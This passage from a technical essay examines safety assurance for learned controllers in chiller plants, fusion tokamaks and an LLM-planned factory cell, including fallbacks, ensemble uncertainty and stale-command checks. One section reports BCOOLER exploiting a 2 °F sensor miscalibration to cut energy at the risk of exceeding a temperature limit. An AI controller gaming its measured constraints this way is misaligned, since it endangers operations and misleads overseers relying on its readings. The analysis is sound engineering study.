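The on-site check doesn't depend on the cloud software, so it can stop a bug there or a garbled instruction from affecting the equipment. It offers less protection against a false temperature reading, because if both sets of rules rely on the same sensor, an instruction can satisfy both and still be wrong for the building. Google also confined the AI to a narrower operating range than the equipment allowed, and accepted smaller savings as a result.

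Whether Google's data-centre cooling system used reinforcement learning depends on the definition. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not classify it as reinforcement learning without a public primary source that rules out predictive control. However, Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, describe their reinforcement-learning algorithm as similar to Google's. For assurance, the label matters less than how the controller chooses actions, and both systems search a learned model's predictions for the best action.

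### How the commercial cooling agent chose its actions

Luo and colleagues worked with Trane Technologies, which supplies building-management systems. The two sites were a university chiller plant that served several buildings and a building with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. In a chiller plant, chillers cool the water that circulates through the buildings, and cooling towers release the heat outdoors. The ordinary controller was a set of rules, called the sequence of operations, that determined which equipment to run and at what set points.

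The learned controller, BCOOLER, received 50 inputs every five minutes and chose 12 settings, such as water temperatures and the number of pumps. Ten neural networks with different random starting weights predicted the results of up to 100,000 candidate actions over the next 15 minutes. BCOOLER discarded an action unless

$$\mu_c + \sigma_c \le u,$$

where $\mu_c$ is the networks' average prediction for a constrained quantity, $\sigma_c$ is the standard deviation of their ten predictions, and $u$ is the limit. Suppose the water must stay at or below 45 °F. An action with an average prediction of 44.6 and a standard deviation of 0.3 passes, at 44.9. One with a lower average of 44.4 but a standard deviation of 0.8 fails, at 45.2.

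From the remaining actions, BCOOLER usually chose the one with the lowest predicted energy use, after adding a similar penalty for disagreement among the networks. About 5% of the time, or some 14 times a day, it instead tried a promising action on which the networks disagreed, to learn more. The training data had to come from the real buildings because there was no accurate simulator.

Disagreement among the ten networks is a useful sign that the training data were sparse, but it detects faulty sensors poorly because every network receives the same reading. If a thermometer drifts but stays within the range seen in training, the networks' predictions can be close to each other and still be wrong.

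### Constraints that nobody had written down

BCOOLER had to satisfy 59 constraints on its actions and 24 on future measurements. It could guarantee the action constraints, such as a chiller set point between 40 and 52 °F, by proposing only actions that met them. Whether it met the measurement constraints depended on the accuracy of its predictions. In the trials it met them most of the time, about as often as the ordinary controller did.

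Drawing up the constraints was difficult. Facility managers could easily recognise a violation, but they had never had to state every limit in advance. Some combinations of constraints left BCOOLER with no permitted action. Others were so tight that the ordinary controller also broke them. The team discovered this by comparing the two controllers' decisions, then worked with Trane to relax limits. Relaxing limits that ordinary operation already exceeded was reasonable, but each such change needs a check that the limit was not protecting against a rare event.

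The rule-based controller had made much the same choices throughout the historical data, so the networks could predict energy use well without taking the actions into account. Ordinary measures of prediction accuracy did not reveal this more basic fault. A controller that relies on such a model has no sound basis for choosing between good and bad actions.

Luo and colleagues caught this with tests of cause and effect. At a cooling load of 200 tons (about 700 kW), for example, running two chillers takes more energy than running one, but at 800 tons it takes less. The engineers changed only the number of chillers in the model's input and checked whether the predicted energy use moved in the right direction and by about the right amount. They assembled a few dozen such relationships from expert knowledge and past data. The combined score on these tests became the main factor in deciding whether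 to deploy a new model, even though some changes that improved the score increased the ordinary prediction error.

To correct the fault, they removed misleading inputs and trained on data from periods when BCOOLER was in control, although the ordinary controller had produced about ten times as much data. They also used fixed rules to choose how many chillers to run, because a chiller could switch on or off at most once every two hours, so a wrong choice lasted far longer than the model's 15-minute horizon.

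### Stuck sensors and old readings

The historical data contained missing values, impossible values, sudden jumps, stuck sensors and readings in different units from the constraints. The team recalculated faulty values from other measurements where they could and dropped the rest from training. They turned the faults found at the first site into a checklist, which made the work at the second site much quicker.

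Detecting sensor drift required comparing instruments. When only one chiller runs, the water leaving it is the same water that enters the common supply pipe, so the temperature sensors at the two points should nearly agree. At one site they did not, and the readings jumped when someone recalibrated the chiller sensors. This check works only while a single chiller is running, so it is worth recording the result whenever that happens.

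BCOOLER learned to exploit a miscalibration between two temperature sensors. One chiller's sensor read 2 °F higher than the sensor in the common pipe, where the limit was 45 °F. The controller therefore set the chiller to 47 °F, which brought the pipe reading to 45 °F and saved energy. Luo and colleagues present this as an improvement, and it is one if the pipe sensor is right. If that sensor instead reads 2 °F low, the water is actually at 47 °F, which is above the limit.

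A repair could also make the learned correction harmful. If the pipe sensor is right and a technician recalibrates the chiller sensor to match it, the old request for 47 °F will produce water at 47 °F, 2 degrees over the limit. BCOOLER retrained every day, but each day added only about 300 examples to the 10,000 or so from a month, so the old relationship could persist for some time. Maintenance staff should tell whoever runs a learned controller before they recalibrate its sensors.

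When data was missing during operation, the software looked back over a set period and used an earlier reading if the gap was small (a last-value hold with a timeout).

The control cycle added further delay. BCOOLER had up to a minute to choose an action, which then stayed in force until the next one five minutes later. An action could therefore still be in force six minutes after the reading it was based on, or 16 minutes after if the software had filled a gap with a value from ten minutes earlier. Cooling could tolerate this because BCOOLER mostly chose set points, while local loops made fast corrections using fresh readings. At Yokkaichi, the AI positions the valves directly, so the age of a level reading has a more immediate effect.

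### Handing control back

The ordinary controller ran each commercial site by default. BCOOLER could send recommendations, but the equipment accepted them only after an operator at Trane switched AI control on. The ordinary controller took over again automatically if BCOOLER violated a constraint by more than a tolerable amount or produced no action because of a bug or conflicting constraints. Either company could also switch AI control off, but only a person at Trane could switch it on again.

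Manual re-entry keeps a marginal fault from switching the plant back and forth between two controllers, and it gives someone a reason to look for the cause. It also helped the team find bad data, since they discovered some sensor problems only through close monitoring or after the system had ejected BCOOLER. But if a hand-back depends on measured violations, a temperature sensor frozen at an acceptable value will never trigger it, however warm the water becomes.

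The fallback has to work when needed, and the two projects differ in how often they use it. The commercial trials alternated daily between BCOOLER and the ordinary controller for three months, with roughly 45 handovers in each direction. At Yokkaichi, the conventional method was for an operator to adjust two valves on the column by hand. After four years of automatic control, some operators may have little recent experience of doing this. Such a plant needs scheduled periods of manual operation, just as it needs regular tests of a standby pump.

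### Are the savings fair comparisons?

| Installation | Reported saving | Compared with | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yokkaichi column | 40% of the steam used to hold the level | Earlier manual control | Yokogawa and its customer |
| Google data centres | About 30% of the energy per unit of cooling | Past performance | Google and DeepMind |
| University chiller plant | 9% of energy | Tuned rules on alternate days | DeepMind, Google and Trane |
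| Mixed-use building | 13% of energy | Tuned rules on alternate days | DeepMind, Google and Trane |

The smallest savings have the strongest evidence. Luo and colleagues alternated controllers daily so that both ran under similar weather and demand. They compared hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads, and excluded the two hours after each handover so that one controller's effects did not distort the other's results. Engineers had also tuned the ordinary rules before the trials, which made them harder to beat. However, the trials covered only part of a year, and BCOOLER saved less when the weather was hot and demand was high.

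Manual control was a fair baseline for ENEOS Materials' own decision, since the plant had failed to automate the task by other means, but it is a weaker baseline for testing whether reinforcement learning was necessary. An operator makes an adjustment every 15 minutes and cannot move both valves at once, while the software can adjust both continuously. Some of the 40% may come from acting more often. A comparison with a newly tuned conventional controller on alternate weeks would separate the effect of more frequent adjustments from the effect of reinforcement learning.

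Google measured its 30% improvement against past performance, so the figure could include the effects of other changes in the data centres. The improvement grew from 12% at launch to about 30% over nine months, which Gamble and Gao attribute to more training data.

No independent body measured any of these results. Yokogawa sponsored Control Global's article, which is based on a talk Sakura gave at Yokogawa's user conference. But ENEOS Materials pays for wasted steam and poor product, so its decision to keep the system running for four years is better evidence that the system is useful than a press release would be.

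The cooling accounts are also older, from 2018 and 2022, so they can't establish how Google cools its data centres in 2026. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes the commercial work as two live experiments rather than a broad, lasting rollout.

### What a quiet record can prove

Suppose a controller fails in any given month with probability $p$, independently of other months. The chance of $n$ months without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on $p$ is the value at which that chance falls to 5%:

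$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For a four-year record, which has 48 months, the bound is about 6% a month, or one failure every 16 months.

| Time without a failure | Failure rate that the record cannot rule out |
|---|---|
| 35 days | One every 12 days |
| 1 year | One every 4 months |
| 4 years | One every 16 months |
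| 300 years | One every 100 years |

Counting shorter periods doesn't help. The 35-day test contained 3,360 quarter-hours, which gives a bound of 0.09% per quarter-hour, but that still allows one failure every 12 days. Seventy-five columns running for four years each without a failure would supply the 300 years in the last row, provided that the columns were similar and did not share a fault, such as a software error.

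The calculation also treats every month as an equal test, although the dangerous failures depend on rare conditions. If the level sensor never froze in four years, the record doesn't show how the plant responds when it does. If it froze twice without causing a failure, the exact formula gives an upper bound of 78% for the chance of failure at the next freeze. Engineers can get more trials by deliberately freezing the signal in a simulator. Three hundred successes there would lower the bound to 1%, but only for the simulated column, which may behave differently from the real one.

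The definition of a failure matters just as much. Sakura's statement covers "model-related problems". Staff might log a wrong valve movement after a sensor fault as an instrument problem, even though a better controller would have rejected the reading. A clean record also reflects the performance of the whole installation, including its limits, interlocks and operators. If the limits blocked a hundred bad commands, there would still be no accident to report, and the AI would look more reliable than it was.

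### The missing accident record

These accounts cover a handful of sites that their owners and suppliers chose to publicise, and companies have less reason to announce a trial that ended badly. The accounts therefore cannot show whether a learned controller has caused an industrial accident elsewhere, and the lack of reported accidents in promotional material is almost no evidence of safety.

Other parts of industry keep better records. The CSB could reconstruct the flooding at Texas City from stored measurements, and NERC counts failures of grid software even when no customer loses power. An equivalent record for learned controllers would include the hours each version had been in control and every hand-back, blocked command and interlock trip. It would also include the readings the controller received and how old they were, which investigators need to distinguish a bad decision from a reasonable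 response to bad data.

Such a record should include BCOOLER's ejections. Luo and colleagues report that some ejections led the team to faulty data, but do not say how many ejections occurred.

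## When the machine differs from the simulator: fusion plasma control

BCOOLER learned from real buildings, and operators at Yokkaichi reviewed their controller's recommendations for months before it moved a valve. Neither approach suits the magnetic control of a fusion plasma, which needs thousands of corrections a second. Operators can't review each correction, so the controller goes from the simulator to the machine in a single step.

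A tokamak is a ring-shaped vessel in which magnetic coils confine a plasma, an electrically charged gas hot enough for atomic nuclei to fuse. Small disturbances in the plasma can grow within milliseconds. The controller cannot measure the plasma's shape directly and must infer it from magnetic sensors around the vessel. *AI Framework for Safely Controlling Fusion* (gHale, 2026) reports that detailed simulations can take days or months to run. Controllers therefore train on simpler ones that leave out part of the physics.

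### Training for the TCV tokamak

*Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (Degrave, Felici and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-documented early case. Researchers from DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center trained neural networks to control TCV, a research tokamak in Switzerland with a vessel 1.5 m high. The usual design combines separate controllers for the plasma's position, current and shape with a program that calculates the shape in real time. A single network replaced all of these. It received about 90 magnetic and current measurements and set the voltages of 19 coils 10,000 times a second. Signal processing and logging took half of each 100-microsecond cycle, which left 50 microseconds for the network.

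The simulator modelled the currents in the coils and vessel and the balance between magnetic force and plasma pressure. It used a few adjustable numbers to represent how pressure and current were distributed inside the plasma, rather than modelling how heating changes that distribution.

The researchers varied three of these numbers within ranges taken from past experiments: the plasma's electrical resistance, its pressure relative to the magnetic pressure, and how strongly the current concentrates at the centre. Each simulated run used new random values and kept them throughout. The network did not receive the values, so training favoured a rule that worked for all of them. Engineers call this method domain randomisation.

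The team also measured the delay and noise of TCV's sensors during a steady plasma and added both to the simulator. During training, the network always acted on the reading from the previous step. The simulated power supplies had a delay, a constant offset and another that varied randomly between runs.

Engineers knew that the simulator still represented some conditions poorly. If a simulated run entered one of them, or broke an operating limit such as the maximum coil current, the run ended with a large penalty. Degrave and colleagues call this "learned-region avoidance". It keeps the controller from learning to exploit errors in the simulator, but only errors that engineers already know about. It also applies only during training, so it cannot block a bad command on the machine.

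The method can handle dynamics that the simulator leaves out, such as a fault in TCV's power supplies. When the current in a coil reversed direction and the requested voltage was too low, the real supply could stick and deliver no current for an extended period, which the simplified supply model did not reproduce. Because this fault was already known, the researchers could penalise coil currents near zero. The trained network learned to raise the voltage as it reversed a current, which avoided the fault on TCV.

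### What matched on the real machine

A conventional controller formed each plasma and then handed over to the network, which ran without adjustment after training. In the basic test, the researchers aimed to keep the current within 5 kiloamperes (kA) of its target and the boundary within 2 cm. The typical errors were 0.62 kA and 0.75 cm. The boundary error is less certain, because the researchers reconstructed the boundary from magnetic measurements, and that reconstruction typically agrees with camera images only to within about 1 cm. A sensor error that affected both the network and the reconstruction could also have gone undetected.

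Other networks produced more difficult plasmas. One held a tall, narrow plasma whose vertical displacement would have doubled in about half a millisecond without control. Another kept two separate plasmas in the vessel for 200 milliseconds.

The most informative test for missing physics used external heating. The simulator did not calculate how this heating affects the plasma's interior, but the network still controlled the plasma, with typical errors of 2.6 kA and 1.4 cm. Heating raises the plasma's pressure, and training had covered a range of pressures. Randomising a parameter can therefore make up for missing physics that acts mainly through that parameter. The errors were larger than in the basic test, but the target shape also differed, so heating may not account for the whole increase.

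Some quantities, including the plasma's height relative to its width, settled at a constant offset from their targets. Degrave and colleagues suggest giving the network a memory to correct this, but warn that such a network might adapt too closely to the simulator and perform worse on TCV. They also say their controllers are not guaranteed to prevent disruptions, in which the plasma suddenly collapses. A tokamak that can't tolerate certain disruptions would need a simpler fallback controller or an interlock.

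The approach has since worked on a second machine. *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues, 2025) describes the first use of deep reinforcement learning for magnetic control on DIII-D, a mid-size tokamak in San Diego.

### When the true gain is higher

A small example shows why a controller that is perfect in a simulator can fail on the machine. Suppose a plasma is $x$ millimetres from its target position, and the displacement grows by 20% per step without control. The controller issues a command $Kx$, and each unit of command moves the plasma back by $g$ millimetres. The number $g$ is the machine's own gain. The displacement follows

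$$x_{k+1} = 1.2\,x_k - gK\,x_k = (1.2 - gK)\,x_k.$$

In the simulator, $g$ is 1, so training selects $K = 1.2$, which removes the whole displacement in one step. The table shows the displacement in millimetres when the same controller runs on machines with higher gains.

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True gain 1.0 | 10.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| True gain 1.5 | 10.0 | −6.0 | 3.6 | −2.2 | 1.3 | −0.8 |
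| True gain 2.0 | 10.0 | −12.0 | 14.4 | −17.3 | 20.7 | −24.9 |

At a gain of 2, every correction pushes the plasma past the target and leaves it farther away than before. The swings grow whenever the true gain exceeds about 1.83.

Lowering $K$ helps, but lowering it too far makes the correction too weak to offset the displacement's own growth. The displacement dies out only if $gK$ is between 0.2 and 2.2. The tank example had no such lower limit because the tank's level error did not grow by itself.

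If the simulator instead varies $g$ randomly from 0.5 to 2, the value of $K$ that does best in the worst case is 0.96. The displacement then shrinks by at least 28% a step anywhere in that range. However, correction is slower at the original gain of 1, where 24% of the displacement remains after the first step. The swings also grow again when the true gain is a little beyond the training range, for example at 2.5.

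No fixed $K$ can cover gains that differ by a factor of more than 11, the ratio of 2.2 to 0.2. If readings are one step old, the upper limit on $gK$ falls to 1, and the factor falls to 5. Delay therefore reduces the model error that a controller can tolerate.

The TCV results support randomisation but don't isolate its effect, because the same controllers also trained with realistic delays, noise and power-supply offsets.

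### Corrections from machine data

Engineers can also measure the difference between the machine and the simulator and correct for it. In the example, the first command was 12 units. The simulator predicted zero displacement, but the actual displacement was −12 mm, so the true gain is $(12 + 12)/12 = 2$. Setting $K$ to 0.6 then removes the displacement in one step.

When readings are noisy, this method works best while control is poor. If the plasma is only 0.5 mm off target, the command is 0.6 units, and a 1 mm error in the next reading changes the estimated gain by about 1.7. Data from a well-controlled machine may therefore be of little use for learning how it responds to commands. BCOOLER's developers had a similar problem with their historical records.

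The calculation also can't distinguish a strong actuator from a bad sensor. The readings would be the same if the command had its simulated effect but the sensor doubled every displacement. The smaller $K$ would stabilise the plasma in both cases, but if the sensor were bad, a safety limit based on its readings would be set at the wrong displacement.

Degrave and colleagues considered refining their networks with TCV data, but they doubted that past experiments were varied enough, and there was little or no data for new plasma shapes. A physics simulator was the better source of data for conditions that the machine had not yet produced.

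Machine data are more useful where the physics models are weak. One example is the tearing mode, an instability that breaks the plasma's magnetic field lines and can end the reaction. A 2026 summary from AIP, a physics publisher, quotes fusion researcher S. Benjamin as saying that tearing modes "remain fiendishly hard to predict with physics models". According to Nuclear Engineering International, a Princeton team trained a network on past DIII-D experiments to predict tearing modes, then used it as the simulator for a reinforcement-learning controller. Princeton Engineering (2024) reports that the model could forecast them up to 300 milliseconds ahead. Such a simulator reflects the real machine, including its quirks, but becomes less reliable as the controller moves away from the conditions in the past experiments.

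The machine can also change between experiments. *New ML framework predicts shifts between shots at DIII-D* (Marlin, 2026) summarises work in which a model that kept adapting to drift in the tokamak's main field coils cut prediction errors by 80%. This is a short forum post about a model meant to diagnose hardware faults, so it's weak evidence about control. Developers plan a similar approach for SPARC, which is Commonwealth Fusion Systems' own tokamak. *NVIDIA и DeepMind взялись за термояд. ИИ будет предсказывать плазму между запусками* (Antipov, 2026) reports that SPARC's digital twin, a simulator kept in step with the machine, is meant to learn from each pulse. Updating a model between pulses at least gives engineers a chance to test the new version before they use it.

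### PACMAN on the DIII-D tokamak

Most learned controllers for tokamaks have been demonstrated separately. PACMAN (Prediction And Control using MAchiNe learning), from Princeton University and the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory, is a single framework for running many of them on one machine. *Enabling Integrated AI Control on DIII-D* (Rothstein, Farre-Kaga and colleagues, 2025) describes its design and five experiments. The work has since appeared in the journal *Nuclear Fusion* (Nuclear News, *PPPL develops framework for unifying tokamak ML control models*, 2026).

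Each cycle has four stages. The input stage collects measurements from other programs and checks them for errors. The model stage uses the measurements to estimate or predict the plasma's behaviour. The controller stage turns the results into commands, using anything from a simple threshold to an optimiser. The output stage checks for conflicting commands, keeps values within minimum and maximum limits, and passes the commands to the programs that run the heating systems and gas valves.

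Models can't use each other's outputs within the model stage, and controllers are separated in the same way. If two models depend on each other, the designers treat them as one. No model therefore has to wait for another, so a future version could run them all in parallel.

The designers aimed for cycles of 5 to 50 milliseconds, and the whole framework typically takes about 20. That is fast enough for most instabilities of interest but too slow for sudden vertical movements of the plasma, which can develop in less than a millisecond. Controlling those movements requires a faster loop, like the one on TCV.

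The system checks its inputs, including whether a temperature is above zero, whether the calculation of the plasma's shape converged, and whether the latest timestamp is too old. If an essential measurement fails, the models that need it don't run, and the controllers that depend on them issue no command. If two controllers send conflicting commands to the same equipment, the output stage sends neither and informs the operators.

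Rothstein, Farre-Kaga and colleagues acknowledge that doing nothing can be more dangerous than taking a bad action. They suggest that a later version could shut the plasma down in a planned sequence. The tank with a frozen reading needed a safe action for the same reason.

The table gives the results of the five experiments. The target time is the cycle time or response time that each task required.

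| Experiment | What it adjusted | Model's running time | Target time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | Particle-beam and microwave heating | 0.8 ms | 50 ms | Controlled the heating within fixed limits |
| Tearing modes | Aim of the microwave beams | 0.6 ms | Under 10 ms | Predicted a mode about 200 ms ahead and avoided it |
| Energy bursts at the plasma's edge | Nothing directly | 0.2 ms | 2 ms | Median warning of about 100 ms |
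| Waves driven by fast particles | Particle-beam power | 0.65 ms | About 5 ms | Detected and controlled the waves |
| Density and rotation profiles | Beams, microwaves and gas | 15 ms | 20 ms | Matched targets at 33 points accurately |

The reinforcement-learning controller was trained offline in a physics simulator. One network assessed the state of the plasma and selected one of three others to set the heating. The edge-burst model sent its predictions to a separate controller. The model's developers could replace a prediction with an artificial signal to test how that controller responded.

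When the predicted probability of a tearing mode rose above 10%, the controller redirected one of the machine's microwave sources to where the mode would form, and at 20% it redirected a second. A false alarm at a low probability therefore disturbed the plasma less than an all-or-nothing response would have.

Of the 200 milliseconds, a typical cycle takes 20, and re-aiming a microwave beam takes about 100 to affect the plasma. That leaves only about 80 milliseconds for the age of the measurements and the delay from the filter that smooths the probability.

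A prevented instability is also hard to tell from a false alarm, because no instability appears in either case. Judging the controller would require matched experiments with and without it, and a count of false alarms. The framework paper leaves detailed results to separate publications, and the news articles rely on the developers' own statements. The experiments therefore show that PACMAN can run varied controllers on a real tokamak, but not how often those controllers make mistakes.

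### What people still decide

Operators set the goals, adjust settings between experiments and rely on fixed limits to protect the equipment, according to *Термоядерный реактор в США предсказал нестабильность плазмы за 200 миллисекунд* (Darth Sahara, 2026). In the fast-particle experiment, for instance, the user chose which type of wave to control and how strongly the beam power should respond. The model could detect five types, but the team passed only two to the controller, which it chose based on how often each type occurred and how accurately the model detected it.

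People are therefore responsible for decisions that take longer than a few seconds, and the software handles the rest. If a limit or gain is wrong, nobody can correct it until the experiment ends.

Installing the first model in PACMAN took months, but the second took a couple of days. Rothstein told gHale that a team could install a model one week and a retrained version the next. This helps research, but each version has only a short operating record before another replaces it. Automated tests have to supply much of the evidence that a long record would otherwise provide.

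### Several models and unfamiliar inputs

Disagreement among models, which BCOOLER used as a sign of uncertainty, can't reveal an error that all the models share. In the plasma example, suppose three models trained on the same simulator estimate the machine's gain as 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1. For a displacement of 10 mm and a command of 12 units, they predict new displacements of 1.2, 0 and −1.2 mm. These predictions nearly agree, so the command looks safe. On a machine with a gain of 2, the new displacement is −12 mm, ten times as large as any model predicted.

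Disagreement is more informative if the models differ in their physics or come from different sets of machine data. A model with a gain of 2 would have predicted −12 mm, and the controller could have chosen a smaller command. Comparing each prediction with what happens next also helps, because it would expose the wrong gain after one step. That is soon enough if the plasma is more than 12 mm from the wall.

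PACMAN's tearing-mode model estimates the probability of an instability within a set time, assuming that the model fits the current plasma. A probability of 5% could mean that the plasma is stable or that it is unlike any in the model's training data.

Detecting unfamiliar inputs addresses that second possibility. The input checks that Rothstein, Farre-Kaga and colleagues describe catch impossible, failed or old values, but they would miss plausible readings that never occurred together in training. The statistical detector from the Texas City discussion could catch that combination.

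A detector that receives only the current state can still be slow to detect a changed machine. If training covered displacements of up to 15 mm, the values 10, −12 and 14.4 in the bottom row of the gain table are all within the training range, and the alarm sounds only on the third step, at −17.3. A detector that also receives the commands can raise the alarm on the first step, because a command of 12 units never moved the plasma that far in training.

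### What carries over to ordinary machines

Most industrial equipment is easier to control than a plasma. A tank or a cooling system changes slowly and usually doesn't run away by itself, so a cautious controller is an option when the equipment's gain is uncertain. Exceptions include the Tennessee Eastman plant and reactors that can overheat. Slower machines also leave more time for checking. TCV's network had 50 microseconds to choose an action, while BCOOLER had up to a minute. Industrial controllers can therefore use larger groups of models, or a safety filter that checks each command before it reaches the machine.

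Building the simulator is often the harder part. Degrave and colleagues note that the magnetic equations they used hold for all present-day tokamaks. A factory may have no comparable equations for a worn valve or a fouled heat exchanger. Without good records, engineers must guess how widely to vary wear and fouling in training. A controller trained on too narrow a range is unprepared for conditions outside it, while too wide a range makes it sluggish.

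Detecting unfamiliar inputs should work better in a factory than on a research tokamak. Researchers create unusual plasmas on purpose, so a strict detector would interrupt many of their experiments. Normal operation is much easier to define in a plant that makes the same product every day, except during start-ups and product changes.

The fusion results provide the least evidence about long operation. Simulated runs for TCV lasted at most one second, and researchers can examine the data after each experiment. A distillation column may run for months while its equipment wears and its sensors drift, and a small constant offset can spoil the product throughout. Rothstein (2026), in *AI-Driven Event Prediction and Fault-Resilient Plasma Control on DIII-D*, expects that fusion power plants will also need to run continuously, in conditions likely to degrade both sensors and actuators, and is working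 on models that tolerate such failures.

A slow, stable machine allows a simple test that is difficult to run on a plasma. Before handing over control, an operator can open a valve by 2 percentage points, wait, and compare the change in level with the simulator's prediction. If the level falls by 6 cm when the simulator predicted 3 cm, the machine's gain is twice what the controller trained on. Repeating the test at several operating points, and again after maintenance, would show whether the difference is growing.

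## Commands that arrive too late: a factory cell

The plasma controllers replaced each command within milliseconds, so an outdated one did not stay in force for long. A factory planner sends separate commands, such as an instruction to restart a conveyor, and may take a second or more to produce each one. If the machine changes in the meantime, a command that was correct when the planner chose it can be dangerous when the machine carries it out. Two studies from 2026 test remedies. One moves the last check into the controller that runs the machine, and the other gives each approval an expiry time. The controller check stopped every outdated command in the tests, but it covers only state that the controller owns and conditions that someone has declared.

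### A restart after a pause

D'Agati, Tricomi and colleagues (2026), in *Execution-Time Validation of Context-Carrying Action Intents in Industrial Cyber-Physical Systems*, describe an assembly station shared by a person and a robot, where the conveyor has stopped while the station waits. A planner built on a language model takes about a second to decide to restart the conveyor and pick the next part, and its proposal may then wait for an operator's confirmation. Meanwhile, an operator pauses the line to clear a jam. The restart command still reaches the controller, correctly formatted but based on a state that no longer exists. D'Agati and colleagues call this the execution gap, meaning the release of an action that was admissible when proposed but no longer is.

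A 1987 accident shows the danger of an unexpected restart, although it involved no planner. According to *Accident Report Detail* from OSHA, the U.S. workplace safety regulator, a worker entered a sugar-bag stacking machine to clear a jam. He moved a misaligned bag that had apparently been blocking a safety light beam, and the machine started up, knocked him down and crushed his limbs, torso and head.

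The timeout in the OPC Foundation's safety protocol catches late messages, but not commands that become outdated between decision and execution. If an operator pauses the line one millisecond after the planner's decision, a command that arrives 50 milliseconds later is still within the timeout, even though it is now wrong. In tests by D'Agati and colleagues, a guard that checked only the age of each decision released every outdated restart command.

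### From decision to effect

To find out where a change can slip through, D'Agati and colleagues separate five moments. The times in the table are invented for illustration.

| Moment | What happens | Example time |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | The planner chooses to restart the conveyor | 0 ms |
| Validation | Checking software receives the proposal and tests its conditions | 2,000 ms |
| Last check | The software tests the conditions again | 2,006 ms |
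| Release | A gateway passes the command to the network | 2,008 ms |
| Effect | The controller starts the conveyor | 2,016 ms |

The planner sends its proposal as an action contract, which D'Agati and colleagues call an action intent. The contract contains the command, the time the planner made the decision, the maximum age of the decision at validation and at release, and the conditions the plant must meet. For the restart, the line must be in run mode and the robot's gripper must be open. Each condition compares one named value with a constant, so the software can determine from the text exactly which data the command depends on.

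Their checking software, XAIR, tests these conditions against a database that holds a replica of the plant's state. XAIR rejects a command if a value is missing or the database is unreachable. It also has to allow for differences between clocks. If the deadline is 3 seconds and the planner's clock may be off by 50 milliseconds, XAIR should accept a measured age of at most 2.95 seconds. The researchers assumed in their experiments that the clocks agreed exactly. Later measurements showed that one computer's clock was off by about 55 milliseconds, which is small compared with the tests' time limits of one to five seconds.

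### Why a check on a replica comes too early

The line's mode belongs to the programmable logic controller, and the database receives each change a little later. In the example, suppose the replica lags by 4 milliseconds. The last check at 2,006 then uses the state of the line at 2,002, and the conveyor starts at 2,016. A pause at any time in those 14 milliseconds escapes. In general,

$$\text{unprotected interval} = \text{lag of the replica} + \text{time from last check to effect}.$$

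Faster equipment shortens both terms but can't make either zero, because information takes time to travel from the controller to the database and back.

This problem is well known in distributed software. Kleppmann (2016), a computer scientist, considers a program that checks whether it still has permission to write to a file and then writes. The computer can pause the program between the two steps, or the network can delay the write. In one incident at the software host GitHub, packets arrived about 90 seconds late. Another check just before the write doesn't help, because the delay can come after that check too. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) describes the same weakness in AI agents that operate web browsers. The page can change during the seconds the model takes to choose a click, and checking the page just before the click reduces the risk but doesn't eliminate it.

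D'Agati and colleagues also tried a stricter database check that tests the conditions and records the authorisation in one indivisible step. This puts every authorisation and update in an exact order, so an auditor can later tell which commands a change overtook. But the command still has to travel to the machine, and the interval between the check and the release was no shorter, at 1 to 2 milliseconds on their main test system and about 4 on small embedded computers.

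The controller can close the interval because it processes pauses and commands in a single sequence. If it checks the line's mode in the same scan that starts the conveyor, a pause can only come before the check, causing it to fail, or after the start, stopping the conveyor as usual.

This works only for state that the controller owns. Suppose the restart also depends on which product the station is making, which a separate scheduling system decides. The controller has only a copy of the product order, so an unprotected interval remains for that condition. *From Version Conflicts to Decision Conflicts* (Lyu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes the same limit in office software, where a check at the target of an action does not cover a policy or budget that another system holds.

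### Conditions, interlocks and version numbers

A condition check tests whether the line is in run mode now, so it can miss a change that someone has already reversed. An interlock can miss the same change because it is a condition check inside the controller's scan.

Suppose the controller gives the line's mode a version number that goes up with every change. The line is running at version 41 when XAIR makes its last check. The operator then pauses it (version 42), reaches in to remove a part, and resumes it (version 43). When XAIR's restart command arrives, the line is in run mode, so the interlock lets the command through. D'Agati and colleagues propose a version-conditional command, which carries the number 41 and runs only if the controller's number is still 41. The controller would reject this command because its number is now 43.

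Kleppmann recommends the same technique for file storage. Once a server has accepted a write numbered 34, it rejects a delayed write numbered 33. In the factory, the planner never communicates with the controller directly, so XAIR has to carry the number between them.

| Check | Pause before the check | Pause between check and effect | Pause undone before the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition, in the database | Blocked | Missed | Missed |
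| Version, in the database | Blocked | Missed | Blocked |
| Interlock, in the controller | Blocked | Cannot happen | Missed |
| Version-conditional command, in the controller | Blocked | Cannot happen | Blocked |

The database can block a pause only after the update has reached it.

Whether a restart should go ahead after an undone pause depends on the plant. If the operator pressed the button by mistake, refusing the command does little harm, because the planner can read the state again and send a new command. If the operator removed the part that the robot was about to pick, the old plan is wrong even though the line is running.

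For the version check to work, only the controller may change the line's mode, and every change must advance the version number. The replica must store each state together with its number, and the check and the start of the action must happen in the same scan. A number must also never recur while an old command could still carry it. The test program did not fully meet this last requirement because its counter went back to zero at every restart and wrapped around after about 327 seconds. The results are still valid because no test included a restart and the deadlines were much shorter than 327 seconds. A working plant would need a larger counter and a separate number that goes up each time the controller restarts.

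XAIR also compares versions only from validation onward. If the operator pauses and resumes the line during the second the planner takes to compute, or while the proposal waits for confirmation, the version number recorded at validation already includes both changes, so the restart goes through. Recording the number when the planner reads the state would prevent this.

Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, tested that arrangement on sixteen kinds of database operation, such as restarting a job or granting access. No unsafe write got through in the scenarios they had planned for when the software that answered the model's query recorded the number, but 4.9% of decisions led to an unsafe write when they used the number the language model wrote in its proposal. One small model, Phi-4-mini, wrote a different number from the one in its input in 43.7% of proposals,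 and some of these wrong numbers happened to match the record after it had changed.

### Pausing a line in 1,100 trials

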